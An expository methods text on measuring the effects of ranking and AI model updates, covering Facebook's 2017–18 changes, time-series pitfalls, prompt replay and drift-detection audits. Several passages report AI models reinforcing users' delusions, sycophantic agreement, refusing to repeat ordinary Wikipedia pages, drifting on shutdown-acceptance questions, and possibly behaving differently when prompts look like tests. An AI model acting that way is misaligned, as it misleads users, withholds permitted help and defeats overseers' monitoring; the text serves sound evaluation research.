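In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) used Twitter as the comparison for Facebook's changes of 2017 and 2018. They counted monthly visits from each platform to 136 news sites, using a panel of more than two million Americans. After Facebook began demoting posts that beg for likes or comments in December 2017, visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter. (They also give the figure as 24%, but their coefficient of −0.149 corresponds to 14%.) The most recently founded sites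 had the largest fall, about 37%. Sites that were good at attracting traffic from search engines seemed to recover within a month.

They found no significant further change after Facebook began to favour friends and family. They estimate a fall of 4%, with a 95% interval from −19% to +14%, so a substantial loss remains possible. Because they count February as the first month after the change, the estimate also includes any effects of the trusted-source and local-news changes announced in January. They suggest that news may have avoided a loss because much of it reaches people through friends' posts.

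The 14% fall is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level and the regression has just two months of data from before the change. Chiou and Tucker checked for an earlier divergence by pretending that the change had happened in November, a placebo date. This produced a fall of about 20% from October, larger than the effect they attribute to the real change. They found the result reassuring because it was not statistically significant, but with so little data a placebo test can easily miss a serious problem. A convincing placebo result would be close to zero and precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the 14% fall.

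Twitter is also an imperfect comparison. People who saw less news on Facebook could have looked for it on Twitter, and publishers could have put more effort into their Twitter accounts. Either response would exaggerate Facebook's relative loss. Twitter had also just doubled the maximum tweet length, in November 2017, which may have changed how people shared links.

### Reliable and unreliable outlets in 2018

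Shaw used the URL dataset to compare the 35 most-shared American news outlets with one another, using reliability ratings from a 2017 survey of the public. In the year after the January 2018 update, shares rose by about a fifth for outlets rated below roughly the level of USA Today and fell by about a fifth for those rated above it. Shaw chose the cutoff from the data, which tends to exaggerate the contrast, as searching for a break date does. But a regression without a cutoff also found that more reliable outlets did worse.

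Shaw's finding may be compatible with the drop in clicks on low-rated domains that Fraxanet and colleagues found that spring. Shaw studied large mainstream outlets, while much of that drop came from sites such as LittleThings. The new ranking could have hurt the worst-rated sites while helping the less trusted mainstream outlets.

Every outlet in Shaw's study got the same update, so the comparison measures how differently it affected reliable and unreliable outlets. An overall rise or fall in news sharing would cancel out, but a general shift in public interest from reliable to unreliable outlets would not. To check for such a shift, Shaw also looked at visits to the outlets' home pages and Google searches for their names, which a change in Facebook's ranking should hardly affect. Neither showed a similar divergence, which is good evidence against a shift in interest.

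Shaw then tries to identify the mechanism. The proposed cause is homophily, which here means how much better a shared article travels between people with similar politics than between people with different politics. Shaw estimated it from

views_j(t+1) = β·views_j(t) + [θ − χ·|i − j|]·shares_i(t) + e

where i and j are political groups numbered from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The equation predicts an article's views in group j next month from this month's shares in group i. The larger χ is, the faster the influence of a share fades with political distance. Controlling for this month's views is meant to account for articles that the ranking already favoured. Shaw reports that χ rose by 117% in early 2018. The underlying coefficient is 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, however, which means that χ more than tripled.

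Shaw uses the date of the update as an instrument to estimate the effect of homophily on news quality. An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. In the simplest case, the estimate is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the cause. Shaw finds that each 1% increase in homophily widens the advantage of unreliable outlets over reliable ones by about 0.39%.

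The calculation fails if the update affected the outcome in any other way. If θ is the true effect of homophily, ΔH the change in homophily and d everything else the update did to the outcome, the estimate is

θ + d/ΔH

Suppose homophily rises by 1 on the logarithmic scale and the gap between the two groups of outlets widens by 0.39. If 0.25 of that came from the higher weight on comments, the true effect of homophily is 0.14, about a third of the estimate. The 2018 update did change the weights on comments and reactions, and both could have affected which outlets did well. A researcher could just as easily have used the same date to calculate the effect of the comment weight instead.

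Shaw considers the trusted-source change the main threat to this calculation, but argues that it targeted fringe sites rather than the large outlets in the sample. If the change did affect those outlets, it should have hurt the less trusted ones, which would have made Shaw's estimate too low. The comment weight is a bigger problem because it could have favoured the same outlets as homophily. So the evidence that the two groups diverged is much stronger than the evidence that homophily caused the divergence.

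### Checks against randomised trials

Researchers can check how far to trust a single interrupted time series by applying the method where a randomised trial has already given the answer. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Comparing winners with losers showed that insurance substantially increased emergency department visits. In *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, Baicker and Svoronos (2019) analysed only the winners' visits, as a single series, and found a large, statistically significant reduction. The corrections recommended in the methods literature did not remove the error.

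Baicker and Svoronos describe several ways such errors can arise. One is a temporary fall just before the event, as when people lose work and then join a job-training programme. This could also affect estimates for Facebook's 2018 change. Projecting the fall forward makes the error worse. Suppose a platform changes its ranking because an engagement index has been falling by 2 points a month, and the index then levels off by itself. Six months later, the projection will be 12 points too low, so the analyst will wrongly attribute a 12-point gain to the ranking change.

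Other checks have been more favourable. In 2014, Fretheim and colleagues re-analysed nine randomised trials in health facilities as interrupted time series, according to a summary by Baicker and Svoronos. Eight of the nine results agreed with the trials, and adding a comparison group corrected the other. But Fretheim and colleagues counted two results as agreeing if their 95% intervals overlapped, so an effect of +5 (interval −1 to 11) would count as agreeing with an effect of −5 (interval −11 to 1).

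The agreement rate of eight in nine may also be too optimistic for platforms. The trials tested changes within health facilities, such as computerised alerts for doctors. Baicker and Svoronos expect single series to work better for local changes like these than for changes to a whole population, because it is easier to know what else happened in a clinic than in a country. A new ranking or model that reaches every user is closer to a population-wide change.

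They also recommend two tests that need no trial. One is to find the strongest break in the series and check whether that break falls at the known date. The other is to test many other dates, because if several of them also produce significant breaks, the series is probably too unstable for a reliable projection.

An analyst can also use false dates to judge the size of the real jump, by running the same regression at 100 dates before the real change and counting how often the false jump is at least as large. If this happens at 12 of them, the real jump is not very unusual. The false jumps come from the same drifting series, so this allows for autocorrelation without estimating it, though neighbouring dates share most of their data. The method requires a long record without other changes. DeepSeek's frequent releases, for example, leave almost no date with four clear weeks on both sides.

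### Choosing a comparison for an AI update

An older model that stays in service can be a good comparison for an updated chatbot. Many providers let programmers pin a specific version of a model, so apps that do this should keep the old model when the chatbot changes. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of the update from those of a major news event, which would affect both. The requests have to be similar, though, so an app for tax advice is a poor comparison for a general-purpose chatbot.

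The provider may also change something around the snapshot, such as a filter. Suppose a new filter covers both the chatbot and apps that use the snapshot, and the share of refused requests rises by 5 percentage points in the chatbot and 2 in the apps. Difference-in-differences gives 3 points, which is the effect of the new model without the filter. The effect of everything the provider changed is the full 5 points.

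Using another provider's chatbot as the comparison series avoids the problem of shared filters, but users can move between the two chatbots. Suppose each chatbot gets 1,000 requests a week, 200 of them hard and 800 easy, and gives faulty answers to 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, for an overall error rate of 10%. The first provider then releases an update that leaves the error rates for hard and easy requests unchanged but annoys some users, who take 100 hard requests a week to the second chatbot. The first chatbot's overall error rate falls to 7.8% and the second's rises to 11.8%. Difference-in-differences would show a false improvement of 4 points, compared with 2.2 points from the first chatbot's series alone.

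A jump in the comparison series on the day of the update can therefore come from an outside event that moved both series or from users switching between services. The analyst should subtract the jump in the first case, but subtracting it in the second makes the error worse. Records that follow people across both services could distinguish the two, but each provider normally sees only its own users. Without such records, the analyst can at least check whether the number and kind of requests at the second chatbot changed on the same day. Rival providers may also time their own releases to compete with the update.

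A region or subscription tier that gets the update later can serve as a comparison within the same company. Regions differ in their elections, school terms and languages, but people rarely change country to get a new model. People do change subscription to get one, and if free users who are keen on difficult tasks start paying for early access, the mix of requests changes in both tiers at launch.

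### Staggered and reversed updates

A staggered release provides several comparisons, especially if the order is random. *Effectiveness of IT-supported patient recruitment* describes such a design at ten German university hospitals. The researchers randomly chose when each clinical trial would start using software to find suitable patients, from 15% to 85% of the way through the planned recruitment period. *Platform evaluation and lessons learned with IT-supported patient recruitment*, a later report on the project, explains that the researchers had judged a permanent control group unfeasible because they expected many of its members to drop out. With random dates, every trial eventually got the software, and an outside event was unlikely to coincide with all the switches.

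An AI provider could draw update dates for countries or groups of accounts in the same way. It is safer to compare each group with those still waiting for the update than with those that already have it, because behaviour in the updated groups may still be changing. Suppose the update immediately raises the rate of some behaviour in the second group by a constant 3 points, while the first group's rate is still rising by 0.1 points a week as people get used to the new version. Comparing the two groups' ten-week averages before and after the second group's switch would subtract 1 point of the first group's growth, giving an effect of only 2 points.

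Some providers will have reasons to update everyone at once. *Implementation of an AI-enabled multimodal emergency care system* evaluates a system for treating sudden cardiac death that started in three Chinese counties at the same time for reasons of fairness, so the researchers had no region for comparison. They varied the assumed delay and adjusted for the number of emergency calls, but they still could not tell what would have happened without the system.

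If a provider withdraws an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, the withdrawal can partly make up for a missing comparison. Linden suggests introducing and withdrawing a treatment repeatedly, and trusting the effect if it appears and disappears with the treatment each time. A provider could do this, but outside researchers can't because they don't control the updates. A single withdrawal is also less informative if a high level of complaints prompted it, because complaints that peaked partly by chance would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Publicity may also change what people ask, for example if they try to provoke the reported fault. Users who left because of the update may not return with the old model.

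### Outcomes an update should not change

An analyst can also look for jumps in outcomes that the update should not affect. For a chatbot, the first message in each conversation is useful to check, because the user writes it before seeing any answer in that conversation. If, on the day of an update, first messages become longer or more of them concern health, the users or their needs have probably changed. The analyst should then be less confident that the model caused a jump in the answers.

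The update itself can contaminate this test, because regular users remember earlier conversations and may adapt their first message to the new version within days, and publicity can attract people with different requests. Measuring first messages hour by hour around an unannounced update would reduce both problems, since there would be no publicity and most users would not yet have had time to adapt. A jump in first messages also does not prove that the answers stayed the same.

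## Replaying fixed prompts beside records of real use

The checks so far all depend on requests that real users sent. With an AI system, a researcher can also write the requests and send exactly the same ones before and after an update. This kind of prompt replay was mostly impossible with a personalised feed. A researcher who opened the same Facebook account in December 2017 and again in March 2018 would have seen different posts even if the ranking hadn't changed, because friends and publishers had posted new ones in between. A chatbot that isn't searching the web doesn't draw on a changing pool of content like this, so the researcher can hold the whole input fixed.

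Replaying fixed prompts keeps the mix of requests constant, so a developer can tell whether the system now responds differently to the same request. It does not show a regulator what users as a whole receive, because only the researcher receives the replayed answers.

Repeating the same prompts also reduces the number of answers needed. To detect a rise from 12% to 15% in the share of answers citing a news source, a researcher comparing unrelated requests needs about 2,000 answers from before the update and 2,000 from after it. If the researcher instead replays one set of prompts, and 5% of them get a citation only after the update while 2% get one only before, the net rise is still 3 points. About 600 prompts are then enough, because the other 93% give the same result both times.

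### Detecting that something changed

Model Equality Testing, a method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin published in 2025, tests for a change by comparing samples of answers. It measures how often two answers differ at the same position. If the system has not changed, answers from different dates should be about as similar as answers from the same date.

A cheaper method looks at probabilities instead of text. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could write, and some programming interfaces return the logarithms of the highest few. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers because they can reveal a change that leaves the most likely token the same. The numbers also vary slightly between identical requests, partly because providers process each request alongside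 other people's, so the method needs a statistical test:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" several times in each of two periods, asking for a single token in reply.
2. Average the log probability of each candidate token in each period.
3. Calculate the average absolute difference, S = (1/n)·Σ |ā_i(after) − ā_i(before)|, where n is the number of candidate tokens and ā_i is the average for token i.
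4. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models whose weights anyone can download. They compared it with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 algebra questions. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

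| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probability of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

They then checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but those endpoints also had a higher rate of suspected changes. Endpoints run by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure averaged about 0.3 suspected changes a year, compared with about 1.1 for the rest. The weights of an open model are public, but the company hosting it can still change the software, the chips or the numerical precision.

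No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, although one added that it makes changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if S was at least 1.0 and 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the candidate tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of further training, but the 37 changes found in the field probably leave out many that small.

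Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that needs only the output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice. The odds between two tokens are

p_1/p_2 = e^(g/τ)

where g is the gap between the model's scores for them and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the scores are tied, each token appears half the time. Suppose an update moves the gap by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token now appears 50.5% of the time, which is almost impossible to notice. At 0.01 it appears 88% of the time. If one token had led by a full point, it would have appeared every time both before and after the update.

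To find near-ties, the researchers send many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one output. This catches an exact two-way tie 75% of the time. For most commercial endpoints, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. They demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only outputs.

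### Why a detected change may not matter

These tests are designed to detect any systematic difference, including many that have no practical effect. In one of the 37 cases, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. Even a large shift in the reply to "x" does not show whether medical answers got better or worse.

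A change that matters can also go undetected. For example, a provider could shorten its answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged.

Detection is most useful for dating a change. Hourly checks that compare one day with the next can date a sharp change to within about a day. That is more than precise enough for a comparison with DeepSeek's release notes, where a match would be informative even if the change were dated only to a three-day interval. To learn what changed for users, a researcher has to replay prompts that resemble real requests and grade the answers.

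### Behaviour and ability

People can easily misread such grades, as a much-debated early study shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

The result for programs came from formatting. The June version put marks around its code that stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March.

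The result for prime numbers was more disputed. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that the first version of the study had tested only primes. They found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite", and that the decline disappeared when they tested composites. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they distinguish capability from behaviour, since a model can have an ability but not show it in response to a given prompt. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) report no evidence of lost capability, only changed behaviour on certain prompts.

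The revised study used equal numbers of primes and composites. The June model still called almost everything composite, which scores about 50% on such a set, while the March model scored 84%. Although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June model had stopped showing any steps. Its answers averaged about four characters, compared with 638 for the March model. A user who relied on that prompt did get worse answers, even if a different prompt would have restored the old accuracy. An interrupted time series of the answers users receive could detect this kind of change in behaviour, but it would not show that GPT-4 had become less capable. Zou himself says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether either of the models studied is getting better or worse.

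### How much of the difference is noise

Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. On opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, while rerunning the same version changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. The reruns let readers estimate how much of the 27% came from ordinary randomness.

Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes such reruns a standard part of the measurement. A disposition here is a model's stable tendency, such as accepting an operator's decision to stop it or declining to seek extra resources. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of these two tendencies, each in six wordings. Every model answers everything twice, and comparing its two sets of answers is a null test, because the true difference is zero. On the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded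 zero in 2 of 40 null tests, as expected by chance.

Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the desired answer around 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that answered less consistently. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A replay study that finds no change should report this figure too, because it may have had too few prompts to detect one.

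To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the share of desired answers on self-interest fell by 1.2 points with the model's reasoning on, too little to distinguish from noise. With reasoning off, the share fell by 30 points for the same trained model. A provider that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change that earlier tests missed, so a replay has to use the reasoning setting that users get. Readings of the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Kaplan studied only two small models and caused the drift deliberately, so these figures may not apply to commercial updates.

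### Audits over several months

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions, such as how the election process works, should have had stable answers. Answers to others could change with events in the campaign, and a small baseline set was unrelated to the election. An update to the whole system could affect answers in all three groups, whereas campaign news should affect only those in the second. To compare answers of different kinds, the researchers converted each one into numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the average answer to that question.

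The models without web access showed sudden shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift had a known cause, an update to GPT-4o. The 3 September shift appeared in several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, including a Claude version that the researchers had pinned. The researchers' own software is at least as plausible a cause as simultaneous updates by two rivals. The researchers switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so they may have changed other settings too. The shift was mild. Before it, Claude typically said that predicting vote shares was impossible, and afterwards it apologised before saying so.

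Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked changes in refusals using AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages and records when they decline. They found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no similar rise for GPT-5. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%.

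The abortion figure rests on two pages out of about ten, and the system tried each page only once per round. GPT-4.1's abortion refusals also rose the following week, so the researchers ran four pages through it 100 times each. It refused to repeat "Abortion" and "History of abortion" every time, and never refused an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although that page had not triggered a refusal before. With that refusal rate, a single attempt would show no refusal one time in four. The reruns show that the refusals were repeatable, but they all took place after the spike, so they don't show the earlier rate. Regular repeats before any spike would have made the comparison much stronger.

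The audit's method also changed on 15 August, when the system began shortening texts that a model had refused as too long and submitting them again. Length had accounted for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first run, so this change alone could make refusals fall between July and late August, but it cannot explain the later rises.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reversal, in 20-turn conversations where another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, under the same model name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in the simulated user or the grading is an unlikely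 explanation.

OpenAI points the alias gpt-5-chat-latest at the GPT-5 snapshot currently in ChatGPT, so a new version behind it was to be expected. There were only two readings, so the change could have happened at any time between them, all at once or in steps. Only the 14 opening messages were fixed. Kimi K2 wrote the rest in response to the answers it got, so a small change in an early answer could grow over the conversation.

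### What fixed prompts leave out

Most replay studies use the programming interface, but people mostly use the chat window, and companies don't disclose which model snapshot runs there. Kirgis and colleagues tested both, with research assistants copying messages into ChatGPT by hand. The table gives the average amount of harmful behaviour per turn, weighted by severity.

| | Programming interface | Chat window |
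|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Improvement | 10.75 | 5.14 |

A study that used only the API would have correctly found an improvement, but one twice as large as in the chat window. Cen and colleagues had also wanted to test chatbots, but usage limits and personalisation prevented them. They would have needed new accounts every day, and their audit cost $33,482 even without testing chatbots.

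Fixed prompts also usually lack a user's history. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they could not test the effect of memory. *DelusionEval* (2026) partly supplies that history by putting earlier conversation before the test message. Delusion-linked behaviour appeared in 32.3% of responses from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% from GPT-5.4. Comparing only the first and last models would have missed the rise in between. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports a similar reversal within three months. The May 2025 release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro very often tried to persuade people on extreme topics, and in some categories the June release did so about 50 percentage points less often.

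A company can make its test prompts more realistic by taking them from its own records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to evaluate forecasts of how often new GPT-5 models would misbehave after launch. The set excludes temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers could do something similar on a smaller scale with chat histories donated by users.

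Prompts also become outdated. Cen and colleagues kept asking about Joe Biden after he left the race to preserve their series. They added Kamala Harris two days after he left, but had no earlier data on her. A researcher who replaces old prompts should run both sets together for several weeks, so that a difference between the sets isn't mistaken for the effect of a model update. Published prompts may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then do better on them than on similar requests from users.

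A system may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results, since the most test-like questions drifted at least as much as the others, but could not rule it out. A provider could also recognise monitoring prompts and return stored answers, although Chauvin and colleagues think being caught would harm its reputation more than the undisclosed update would. Legal terms are another obstacle, as Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking, explicitly or through clauses on competing products that could cover it.

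### Combining replay with usage records

Replay and usage records have different weaknesses, so a researcher with access to both can use each for what it does best. The design has four steps:

1. Replay supplies the date. A cheap detector runs every hour, and a set of realistic prompts runs every day, with a few sent through the chat window to check that it changed at the same time. If the release is staged, the result is a range of dates.
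2. Usage records supply the outcome. The researcher takes a dated sample of answers to real requests and grades all of them with one fixed grader.
3. Reweighting handles the mix. The researcher weights each week's rates by the shares of request types from before the update.
4. A comparison series handles outside events. The researcher subtracts the same measure for a system that did not change.

Finally, the researcher runs a segmented regression on the resulting gap, with T set to the date from the replay. Taking T from the replay avoids the penalty for searching the outcome series for a break. Prompts about current news are a poor choice for the replay because the news could move both series. Step 3 applies to the developer's question. To answer the regulator's question, the researcher adjusts only for changes in the mix that the update did not cause.

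Researchers have to start the replay before the update. Afterwards, they can still ask people to donate old conversations, but they can collect the previous version's answers to new prompts only if the provider still offers that version.

### A case in which the two disagree

Suppose researchers want to know whether an update made a chatbot more likely to agree with users' mistaken claims. Replaying fixed prompts shows that the change happened on 12 May. Requests for personal advice made up 20% of real use before that date and 25% afterwards. The replay averages below use the mix of requests from before that date. Neither the replay results nor the records of real use showed a trend before the update.

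| Answers that agree with a mistaken claim | Replay before | Replay after | Real use before | Real use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 15% | 9% | 20% | 24% |
| Other requests | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Average | 7% | 4.2% | 8% | 8.25% |

Replay shows an improvement of 2.8 points, while the average in real use hardly moves. Part of the gap comes from a change in the mix of requests. With personal advice held at 20% of requests, the rate in real use after the update is 7.2%, an improvement of 0.8 points. If the comparison chatbot's rate rose by 0.5 points over the same weeks, the estimated improvement is 1.3 points, still less than half the replay figure.

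Replay and real use match for other requests, so the remaining disagreement must come from personal advice. The researchers therefore separate the first answer in each conversation from later ones. Suppose each group makes up half of the personal-advice answers. First answers improved from 15% to 9%, exactly as in the replay, but later answers rose from 25% to 39%. The replay could not have detected that rise because it used single messages.

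The update may have made the model more agreeable in long conversations, or users may have started having different conversations. To find out which, the researchers can have both versions write the next answer in conversations saved, with users' permission, before 12 May. If the old version agrees with the mistaken claim 25% of the time and the new one 39%, the update made the model more agreeable. If both agree 25% of the time, the cause is more likely a change in users' conversations or in a part of the chatbot that the test leaves out, such as memory. But the saved conversations contain the old version's earlier answers, so this test would miss any tendency of the new version to become more agreeable after its own flattering answers.

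Other disagreements call for different checks:

| Replay | Real use, with the mix held fixed | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | No change | Only the programming interface changed, or the prompts resemble few real requests | Replay in the chat window, with prompts from donated histories |
| No change | Jumps | A chatbot-only change, long conversations, a shift within request types, an outside event or recognition of the test | Replay saved conversations and examine first messages |
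| Jumps | Jumps by less | The rollout is incomplete, or users have adapted their prompts | Compare users by version and prompts by date |
| Jumps | Jumps the other way | The update affects different kinds of request differently | Split both series by topic and conversation length |

The timing of the disagreement can narrow down these explanations further. If the result from real use moves gradually towards the replay result over several weeks, a staged rollout is the likely reason. If it jumps with the replay result and then drifts back while the replay result stays at its new level, users have probably changed how they write their prompts.
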